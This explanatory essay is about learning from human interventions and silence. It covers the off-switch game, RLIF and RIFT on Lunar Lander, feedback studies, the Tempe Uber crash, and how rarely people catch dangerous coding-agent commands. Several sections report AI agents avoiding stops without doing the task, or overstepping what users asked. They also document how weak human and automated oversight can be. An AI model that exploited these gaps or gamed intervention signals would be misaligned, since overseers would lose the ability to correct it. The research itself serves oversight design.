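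The overseer also needs to understand what they see. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A toddler might watch the road intently and still not know whether the car was driving well.

### The cost of stepping in

In the off-switch game, the human loses nothing by stopping the agent. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, list this as one of the game's three key assumptions, along with the human being rational and the game lasting a single round. If she loses k by stopping the agent, perhaps through lost work or an uncomfortable jolt, she should stop it only when U is below −k. Her silence then shows only that U is at least −k. In the example with three possible values, if k were 7, she would let even the plan worth −6 go ahead, and the agent would learn nothing from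 her silence.

The margin that RLIF's simulated overseers allow before they step in, written δ, has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible policy. One part of the limit depends on how good the overseer's own policies are, both the one she acts on and the one she judges by. The other part is

δε / (1 − γ)

where ε is how often the agent's actions differ from the ones those policies would choose, and γ is 1 minus the discount per step. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and a discount of 1% (γ = 0.99), this comes to 2, on a scale where the highest possible total reward is 100. With δ = 0.5 it is 10. These are worst cases, and an agent may do much better, but a more tolerant overseer leaves more room for mediocre behaviour.

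In principle, the overseer could tolerate less and less error until her silence meant "as good as I would have done". She would then have to correct every small flaw and do much of the driving herself, as the strictest simulated overseer did in experiments by Spencer and colleagues.

### All the ways to avoid being stopped

In *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) use geometry to show how much can still be wrong with an agent's behaviour once it has learned to avoid interventions. They consider an overseer who can intervene only by emergency stop.

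Under any policy, the agent spends a certain share of its time taking each action in each state. If each policy's shares are treated as the coordinates of a point, the points for all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides. The rate at which the overseer stops the agent is a weighted sum of the shares, so the policies with the fewest stops make up a *face* of this shape, which can be a corner, an edge, a flat side or occasionally the whole shape. If the overseer objects to many kinds of behaviour, this face may be a single corner, which leaves the agent only one way to behave. If she objects to very few, the face is large, and good and bad policies tie for the fewest stops.

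In symbols, d(s, a) is the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The probability that the overseer stops that action is φ(s, a). The rate of stops is then

I(d) = Σ φ(s, a) · d(s, a)

and the face D_min contains every possible d for which I(d) is as low as it can be. If r\* is the reward that the overseer really cares about, a policy earns Σ r\*(s, a) · d(s, a), or ⟨d, r\*⟩ for short. The *informativeness* of the interventions depends on the largest difference in this reward between any two points on the face:

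gap = sup ⟨d − d′, r\*⟩, for d and d′ in D_min

("Sup" is short for supremum, here the largest value.) The interventions are more informative when the gap is smaller. If the gap is at most ε, any policy that minimises stops earns within ε of the best policy on the face. If the gap is large, a policy that minimises stops could be good or bad.

A cleverer way of choosing from the face can't solve this in general. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever the face contains at least two points, any method that picks one of them will pick wrongly for some possible reward. Their proof takes another point on the face and a state and action whose share differs between that point and the chosen one. A reward that depends only on that share and favours the other point would leave every stop and every silence the same, but the choice would be wrong.

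### The lander that stays in the air

Lunar Lander is a simple simulated task in which an agent has to set a spacecraft down in a landing area. Suppose the overseer stops the craft only when it descends too fast near the ground, and the agent can do only three things: land gently (worth 1), hover (worth 0) or dive (worth −1).

A policy can mix these three behaviours in any proportion. The overseer stops only dives, so the policies with the fewest stops are those that never dive. Their rewards range from 0 to 1, so the gap is 1. If she also stopped the craft for hovering too long, only the policy that always lands would have the fewest stops, and the gap would be 0.

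Pronovost and colleagues ran the full simulation with several rules of this kind, including one based on vertical speed and one on horizontal movement. Agents trained with RLIF learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground. This is probably easier to learn than a gentle landing, since a clumsy agent near the ground will often be falling too fast. The results also varied widely between training runs, because every way of avoiding a stop is equally good under the rule.

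The simulated overseer applied its rule perfectly and never missed a fast descent, and the agent learned exactly what the training rewarded. The failure came from treating the absence of a stop as a sign that the craft was doing its job.

### Filling the gap with an earlier policy

To choose a good policy from a large face, the training software needs some other source of information. Pronovost and colleagues use the policy that the agent had before anyone began stopping it, which they call the *prior policy*. It may come from copying demonstrations or from training in simulation, and it only has to be partly competent. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), penalises the agent for stops and also for departing from the prior policy. At each step the agent's expected reward is

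−φ(s, a) − ω · D(π, π₀)

where π is the new policy and π₀ the prior one. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their probabilities for each action differ in the current state, and is zero if they are the same. The designers choose ω to set the importance of staying close to the prior policy. Setting it to zero turns RIFT back into RLIF.

If ω is tiny and some policy can avoid stops altogether, the stops determine which actions are allowed, and the agent prefers those that were more likely under its prior policy. Pronovost and colleagues prove that in the limit, the agent behaves as if it earned log π₀(a | s) for each allowed action, plus a bonus for varied behaviour. RLIF, by contrast, gives every allowed action the same reward. A lander whose prior policy usually heads for the landing area will keep heading there, but more slowly.

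In most of the experiments ω was 0.001, which is enough to matter. If the agent's action differs from the prior policy's by 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, the penalty is about 0.05. Twenty such steps are penalised about as much as one stop, so the prior policy can do more than break ties.

Pronovost and colleagues tested the method with a simulated overseer who knows the value of every action and steps in when the agent's choice is worse than the best one by more than B. For the lander, they set B to 5, 3 or 1, for interventions of low, medium and high informativeness. Starting from a prior policy that landed successfully about half the time, RLIF did well only with highly informative interventions. RIFT did better at every level, by the most when the interventions were least informative. The researchers chose the values of B by looking at how well RLIF performed, so its decline is partly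 built into the test, and RIFT's success with the same weak signal is more interesting. In one set of runs without missed or false stops, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and RLIF 66%. The best value of ω was higher when the interventions were less informative, though any value within a factor of ten of the best seemed good enough.

RIFT also landed the craft under the simple rules that had kept RLIF in the air. When the overseer objected only to horizontal movement, the craft sometimes crashed into the ground, which the rule didn't cover. In another test, the overseer stopped descents at speeds that even an expert pilot would use. The RIFT agent learned to approach more slowly than the expert, and sometimes circled back to try again after a failed attempt.

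The prior policy has to contain information that the interventions don't. To test this, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior policy from scratch using only the stops as a reward. It succeeded about half the time, much like the one in the main experiment, but with it RIFT had no meaningful advantage over RLIF. A policy's success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it will make a useful prior. A random prior policy was worse than none. With ω set to 100, the agent stayed close to its prior policy and did not improve.

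All of these overseers were programs, but Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, tested a related idea with a person overseeing a real robot arm and hand. The operator used a foot pedal to take over, but only when the robot was about to drop an object or leave its workspace. The system, called WHIRL, learned to predict these takeovers and avoid situations that led to them, while making small adjustments to a policy copied from demonstrations. It picked up a LEGO piece in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 19 for the copied policy and 23 for a version that also learned from takeovers but didn't predict them. This is encouraging, but the study had only one operator and one training run for each method on each task. WHIRL's predictive model also predicted other things, such as whether the task would succeed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit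 of predicting takeovers.

Yin and colleagues kept the predicted takeovers out of WHIRL's estimates of long-term reward because takeovers describe the operator's behaviour, not the task. WHIRL gets a separate reward for completing the task. An operator who follows this rule will stay silent while the hand hovers over the LEGO piece without picking it up, so only the task reward distinguishes hovering from success.

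## What do people mean when they give no feedback?

The simulated overseers described so far followed rules that researchers had written, so the researchers knew exactly what silence meant. People have their own rules for when to give feedback, so two attentive people can watch the same move, agree about how good it was, and still differ in whether they say anything.

### Telling people how the agent will read silence

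In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues asked 26 volunteers to judge moves in Pac-Man, a video game in which a character eats pellets in a maze and avoids a ghost. After each move the character stood still for a moment, and the volunteer could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. On average, volunteers pressed neither key 30% of the time.

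After a practice round, each volunteer judged two five-minute videos without any instructions about silence. The researchers then split the volunteers into two groups of 13. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, so its members could stay silent while Pac-Man played reasonably well. They told the other group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, so its members could stay silent while Pac-Man played poorly. Everyone then judged the same videos again, flipped left to right so they looked new.

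A learning agent used these verdicts to help it choose moves while it also learned from the game's score. Suppose a move in some state has received Δ more "correct" verdicts than "bad" ones. The agent puts the probability that the move is good at

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where C is the assumed chance that a verdict is right, here 0.7. One "correct" gives a probability of 0.7, two give 0.84, and one "bad" gives 0.3. A move without a verdict stays at 0.5. If the software counts silence as "correct", one silence is enough to raise a move to 0.7.

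Every agent eventually learned to play well, so Cederborg and colleagues compared how quickly each one learned, measured by its average score over the first 1,000 games.

| Source of the verdicts | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| A program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
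| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

On board 3, people's verdicts were worth 59 points when they had no instructions about silence, but only 17 when they believed that silence meant "good". Telling them that it meant "bad" made almost no difference. The wording of the "good" instructions may partly explain the drop. They asked people to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, so people may have pressed it for moves that were merely second best. The program similarly marked as bad any move that differed from its own strategy, even one that would also have won, and it scored about the same. But each group had only 13 people, so a few unusual teachers could have had a large effect.

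Cederborg and colleagues also kept people's feedback fixed and varied how the agent interpreted their silence. The agent learned fastest when it took silence to mean "good", even with feedback from people who had just been told that silence would mean "bad".

A further test weakens this seemingly strong support for the silence-as-approval assumption. The researchers made up two sets of verdicts, labelling every move in the videos good in one and bad in the other. The agent did significantly better with the first set. The researchers had played the games in the videos and won some, whereas a player who moves at random almost always dies. Anything that pushed the agent towards the moves in the videos was therefore likely to help, whatever the volunteers meant by their silence. Cederborg and colleagues think that people may tend to mean "good" when they say nothing, but they want to see tests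 on other tasks before concluding that.

### Trainers who reward and trainers who punish

Dog trainers often give a treat for the right behaviour and ignore the wrong behaviour. A dog trained this way should take silence to mean it did the wrong thing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, looked for the same habit in people training a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran in one of four directions. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

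The researchers sorted the training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct moves, and whether the trainer responded to more than half of the wrong ones. The trainers were volunteers, some from dog-training forums, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. The figures for paid workers cover three of the tasks on the site and leave out sessions in which the dog learned less than half of what it should have.

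| Trainer's habit | What silence suggests | Volunteer sessions | Paid sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly rewards | The move was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Rewards and punishes | Little either way | 93 | 446 |
| Mainly punishes | The move was right | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely does either | Little either way | 3 | 10 |

Only 10 of these 746 sessions had a trainer whose silence clearly suggested approval, but all the trainers had a reward button. A safety driver has a steering wheel and a brake, which she can use to punish the car but not to praise it, so the car's designers have left her no way to show approval except silence. The results for the cartoon dog suggest that few people would use silence this way if they could also give rewards.

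### Working out a trainer's habit

Loftin and colleagues built a learner that takes the trainer's habit into account. They had introduced it in an earlier paper, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. It is called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning, and it describes a trainer with three numbers. The first, ε, is the chance that she misjudges a move. The second, μ⁺, is the chance that she says nothing about a move she thinks is right, and μ⁻ is the same for a move she thinks is wrong. The probability of silence is then

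- after a correct move: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻
- after a wrong move: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

One set of simulations used ε = 0.05, with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9 for a trainer who mainly gives rewards. This trainer stays silent after 14% of correct moves and 86% of wrong ones.

Suppose a rat appears somewhere new, and the dog considers all four directions equally likely to be correct. It runs left and the trainer does nothing. To update its beliefs, the dog multiplies the probability of "left" by 0.14 and that of each other direction by 0.86, then rescales them to add up to 1. The probability that left was correct falls from 25% to 5%. With a trainer who mainly punishes, 0.14 and 0.86 swap places and the probability rises to 67%. With a trainer who rewards and punishes equally often, it stays at 25%.

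SABL must be given the trainer's habit in advance. A second version, I-SABL (the "I" stands for "inferring"), infers it from how the trainer responds to moves that earlier rewards and punishments have already shown to be right or wrong. Suppose the dog starts with no idea which of the three habits its trainer has. It makes a move that it knows is wrong, and she says nothing. The chance of that is 86% if she mainly rewards, 14% if she mainly punishes and 10% if she does both, so the probability that she mainly rewards rises from 33% to 78%. If the dog now runs left after an unfamiliar rat and she is silent again, the probability that left was right drops from 25% to about 10%.

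The full algorithm allows μ⁺ and μ⁻ to be anything from 0 to 1. It estimates the trainer's habit from its current guess about the right moves, uses that habit to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. For each position of the rat it chooses the direction with the highest value of

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

Here α is positive. β is positive if the trainer seems to stay silent mainly after correct moves, and negative if she seems to stay silent mainly after wrong ones. Assuming that silence means approval amounts to making β positive for every trainer.

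Loftin and colleagues measured how misinterpreting silence affects learning, using simulated trainers who taught an agent one of 192 possible tasks on a grid. When the trainer mainly gave rewards, an agent given this information identified the task after 65 steps on average. I-SABL took 69 steps, and an agent that ignored silence took 153. An agent that treated silence as approval failed to learn the task in most runs.

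Silence was very useful when the agent interpreted it correctly. When a trainer mainly punished, an agent that accounted for this habit needed an average of only 11 rewards or punishments to identify the task, while one that ignored silence needed 37.

I-SABL also did well with real people. In a study where most participants had dog-training experience, it learned the right response to every rat in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version of SABL that ignored silence. Only 26 people finished training at least one dog, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

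### Praise that fades

Trainers can change how they give feedback as the agent improves. In the first volunteer study, trainers began 64 sessions by mainly rewarding, but in 10 of these they were also punishing mistakes by the second half. *Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, reports that this switch often coincided with better performance by the dog. One trainer explained that they had let early mistakes pass because the dog was new to the task. This trainer's silence therefore meant that an action was wrong but excused at the start, and something closer to acceptable by the end.

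People also tend to stop praising an agent once it seems to have learned its task. Cederborg and colleagues list this among the reasons why human feedback is poorly suited to standard learning algorithms. An early example was Cobot, a software agent in an online chat world called LambdaMOO. Over five months it took 63,123 actions on its own initiative, and users rewarded or punished about 5% of them. Its average reward fell over that time, even as it learned what two of its most dedicated trainers liked. The trainers had less reason to respond once Cobot was behaving as they wished.

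This is a problem for software that counts silence as a reward of zero and averages the results. A move that earned +1 five times and then met with silence 45 times averages 0.1, while a bad move that someone gave +1 by mistake and the agent never tried again averages 1.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people judge a move partly by what they expect. They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Some people first saw two runs by a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares. Others saw an alright dog that took an unnecessary detour, or a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third run every dog took the detour, and people rated its first step on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" in the middle. The average rating was 9.8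 after the bad runs, −18.3 after the alright runs and −10.8 after the good ones. On average, people praised the step if they expected worse and punished it otherwise. Presumably, people with expectations somewhere in between would have given the same step no feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating feedback as an estimate of a move's *advantage*, meaning how much better the move is than what the agent usually does in that state. Suppose one move is worth 10 and the only alternative is worth 4. If the agent makes the better move a quarter of the time, it averages 5.5, so the better move has an advantage of 4.5. That advantage falls to 0.6 when the agent makes the move 90% of the time and to zero when it always does, so praise fades as the good move becomes normal. Their learning algorithm, COACH, leaves the policy unchanged when there is no feedback, so the trainer's silence doesn't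 undo what the agent has learned.

But an agent that always makes the worse move has an advantage of zero too. On this account, silence means "no different from usual", which may be good or bad. The experiment also doesn't fit the account perfectly. The alright dogs behaved the same way in the third run as in the first two, so their advantage was zero, but people punished them instead of giving no feedback.

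### Chat users who say nothing

People training a cartoon dog know that their reactions matter, but someone who asks a chat assistant for a recipe usually just wants the recipe. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined nine weeks of conversations with Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers. The 372 users in the sample clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of turns, and 2% of conversations contained at least one such rating.

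People give more feedback in their messages. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations with language models. In the later turns of long conversations, more than half the messages contained some feedback on the previous answer, often negative and rarely praise. If people complain readily and seldom give praise, silence might seem to mean that they found the answer acceptable.

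But only some of the people who get a bad answer stay to complain. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used AI models to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and the other 9% were mixed. If users also made no complaint in the conversations without failures, about 87,000 conversations had no complaint, and 57% of those contained a failure.

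Many users had no second turn in which to object, since 63% of the conversations were one question and one answer. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. Some users may have been happy with a wrong answer because they didn't know it was wrong. Their silence was then sincere approval, but still a poor label for training.

Newer models fail less often. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-question prompts to four models from 2025 and 2026, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. At that rate, software that counted silence as approval would be right more than 90% of the time even if nobody complained. As with the Pac-Man videos, the labels can be mostly correct because the behaviour is mostly good, even though the silence provides no information.

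How often people speak up also varies from person to person. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the AI. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because an AI rated each user's skill from the same conversation and counted passive acceptance against them. The gap still matters for training, because if the software takes silence as approval, novices will appear to be the most satisfied users.

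An outsider can misjudge whether a user was satisfied, so *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 messages in the study, 17.8% came straight after such an answer. The researchers tested whether software could identify these messages from the text. They scored it by average precision, which is roughly the share of flagged messages that did follow a dissatisfying answer, averaged over looser and stricter settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%, and the best methods scored about 33%.

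In one small study, a user asked for an Instagram profile for a shop selling Apple Watches, disliked the result, and replied only "SHORTER", which reads like an ordinary request. Most of the dissatisfaction among people who replied was hard to detect. The study counted only people who wrote another message, so it missed anyone who gave up after a bad final answer.

### Does training on these signals help?

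Liu and colleagues report that simply training a model towards answers that users praised and away from those they complained about can make the model worse. Praise was a poor guide to quality. Some of it came from users who were trying to get the model to do something harmful and encouraged it when it complied.

The researchers tried using the content of complaints instead. If a user asked for more detail, a stronger model rewrote the original answer with more detail, and they trained on the new version. This helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. In one of their two datasets, a separate model compared the rewritten answers with answers the stronger model had written from scratch. It chose the rewritten answers 48% of the time when it could see the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it couldn't. Adapting an answer to one person's complaint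 may make it less suitable for others who ask the same question.

Silence is a weaker signal than the statements these experiments used, and developers who also train on silence would need to interpret it at least as carefully.

### Fitting the interpretation to the person

Designers can partly decide what silence means by telling people how the software will interpret it, but this can backfire. On board 3 in the Pac-Man study, a sentence intended to make silence clearer removed most of the benefit of having a teacher. A company that tells its safety drivers "we treat uncorrected driving as good" should check whether this changes what they correct, and whether the car learns better as a result.

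Silence also needs to be interpreted differently for different people. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that it may mean "acceptable but perhaps not the best" from one teacher, "bad but not disastrous" from another, and nothing from a third. I-SABL can learn such differences, but only because its trainers sometimes reward or punish moves explicitly, which lets it infer whether each trainer's silence tends to follow good moves or bad ones. The engineer in the learning car never says that anything was good, so the software can't tell from her log alone whether she is a demanding driver in a good car or a tolerant driver in a mediocre one. Asking her about a few uncorrected moments after each drive would help, but her answers would need updating as her expectations rise with the car's ability.

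Even then, SABL's model assumes that the trainer judges every move before deciding whether to respond. A trainer who looks away half the time will be silent more often after both right and wrong moves, and the software will treat her inattention as a tendency to give little feedback.

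## How often do overseers miss what they should stop?

The *detection rate* is the probability that an overseer intervenes on behaviour that deserves it. If the engineer in the learning car catches 95 of every 100 bad manoeuvres, her silence is good evidence that a manoeuvre was fine, but it is very weak evidence if she catches only 15.

Psychologists have studied several reasons why people miss faults. Attention fades the longer a person watches. People check a system less when it usually works, and they overlook rare faults even while searching for them. An intervention log looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a break may restore a tired engineer's attention, but it won't make her more sceptical of a car that has handled the same junction forty times.

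### Watching for a long time

People get worse at detecting signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Researchers have since found similar declines in people who monitor computer networks for intruders, supervise partly automated trains or watch over industrial processes, all jobs with long periods in which nothing needs doing.

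In Mackworth's test, anyone who looked away for a second could miss the signal for good. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes such tasks from medical screening, where the image stays up until the expert moves on to the next one. A safety driver's work is like Mackworth's test. Approving an AI agent's commands is closer to medical screening, because each command stays on the screen until the programmer clicks. A few seconds of daydreaming needn't make the programmer miss a dangerous command, so if one is approved, there is probably another reason.

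### Checking less because the system usually works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a PC flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Each person steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to notice.

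For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures. Both groups had worked for the same length of time, so the vigilance decrement can't explain the difference. People seem to keep checking a system only while its performance keeps changing.

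People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. When they also had to manage steering and fuel, they shifted their attention to the work that seemed to need it.

Complacency is hard to train away because dividing one's attention like this is usually sensible. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and found complacency in experts as well as novices, mainly when other tasks competed for attention. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A programmer with a coding agent nearly always has a competing task, which is the project she is using the agent for.

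### Missing faults because they are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. This increase in misses when targets are rare is called the *low-prevalence effect*. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar result with luggage, in which people missed about 20% of weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when 2% did.

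Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested experts who read mammograms for breast cancer. The experts missed 30% of the test cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where cancer was common. So more than half of the cancers missed in the clinic were ones that experts could find when cancer was common.

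An overseer's overall detection rate can hide how often they miss rare faults. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items to look for. Players spotted 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. An overseer could likewise catch most of an agent's everyday mistakes but miss most of those that happen once a year.

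The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was mixing in bursts of trials where targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. But this also raised the *false alarm rate*, which for an overseer is the probability of intervening on acceptable behaviour.

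These experiments used still images, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which drivers were also less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare. A safety driver could therefore notice a smaller share of the car's mistakes simply because the car makes fewer of them, even if she trusts it no more than before.

Long runs of displays with no target are boring and people's minds wander, so the effect of rarity is hard to separate from that of fading attention. A recent experiment makes it harder. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, the software asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something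 else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

If this finding holds more widely, overseers miss rare faults partly because their attention lapses, and keeping them alert would help more than the failed remedies suggest. But people may not report their daydreaming accurately, and a target that appears in one of every ten displays is far more common than breast cancer, which screening finds in three or four of every thousand women.

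### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the safety driver's actions in unusual detail because a camera in the car had filmed her.

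The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier positions. When it detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking for a second. Uber's engineers had designed this delay to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the safety driver take over if the danger was real.

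She was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and kept her eyes there for the next five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour. The Board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

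The driver had four traffic violations from the previous ten years, two of them for speeding, but nothing in her record at Uber suggested she was careless. She had completed the route 73 times with the software in control, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award the previous autumn. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the console. On an earlier pass along the same road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, watching television. At the learning car's rate of ten decisions a second, software that took silence as approval would have labelled 265 decisions acceptable in that time.

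The Board called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and cited research showing that people get worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and deciding to stream a show is a more deliberate lapse than the flight-simulator volunteers' neglect of a dial. But complacency helps explain why a driver with a good record at work felt able to do it, since she had had little reason to look up on earlier trips.

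Uber could have found out from the cameras facing the driver in its cars, but supervisors told the investigators they rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy over about ten months. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's recordings before the crash.

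About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person took notes about the software and the road. A new tablet made note-taking easier, so Uber gave the job to the driver, who then had to look away from the road occasionally. The Board judged that this added to the driver's workload and removed a safeguard, since a second person can spot hazards and reminds the driver to pay attention. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had two people in each car again. It had also installed cameras that alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds.

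### Approving a coding agent's commands

Anthropic has measured the detection rate of people who approve a coding agent's commands. In August 2026, it announced that *auto mode* would become the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic compared this check with human review in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people's detection rate was 13.6%.

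A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and Anthropic ran the automated check on the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

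| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Check let it through** | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the commands and the check caught 937, or 89%. Together they would have caught 943, only six more than the check alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the vigilance decrement, complacency and the low-prevalence effect, because a tester at the fiftieth prompt has been working for longer, has seen the agent behave well dozens of times, and has learned that danger is rare. People who click through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would lower the later figure. But the early figure may matter more, because testers were already missing five in six dangerous commands before they'd had much time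 to tire or grow complacent in that session. Habits from earlier work with similar tools could be part of the reason.

At these detection rates, an approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous and people approve every harmless one. At a detection rate of 13.6%, they also approve about 86 of the dangerous ones. They approve about 9,986 commands in total, and 0.87% of those are dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands. As with the chat users who didn't complain, training labels based on these approvals would be about 99% correct, but almost entirely because the agent mostly behaves well.

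There are good reasons to doubt that programmers at work miss quite this much. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and a programmer might well check more carefully if a command would delete her own project. The testers were also paid to complete a session, and some may have guessed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people usually try harder when they know someone is evaluating them.

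Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was justifying a change to its product. The announcement doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who refuses every command would catch every harmful one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary commands in the company's internal use, but missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic's engineers wrote that the check was no replacement for careful human review of critical systems, whereas the experiment compared it with typical review, which evidently wasn't careful.

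### What users do outside the laboratory

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The figure alone can't show that, because most commands are harmless, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic adds that when the agent presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39% of the plans, so they are willing to refuse. But plans are not quite comparable to permission prompts. People reject a plan because they want the work done differently, and they can reasonably disagree with a plan in many ways, while they usually have much less to object to in a command that lists the files in a folder. Plans also come up less often, take longer to read and bear directly on what the user wants, all of which make them easier to review well.

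Many users have turned off at least some approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A log of a session without prompts may contain no refusals because the user was never asked to approve anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

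The errors in the cases with unclear prompts come from missing information rather than inattention. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. Uploading a file, for example, may be harmless or disastrous depending on what the agent copied into it ten steps earlier. Even a fully attentive reviewer who sees only the upload request would get some of these cases wrong.

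People do much better when faults are common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money, sending messages and deleting files. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually let through about 40% of these.

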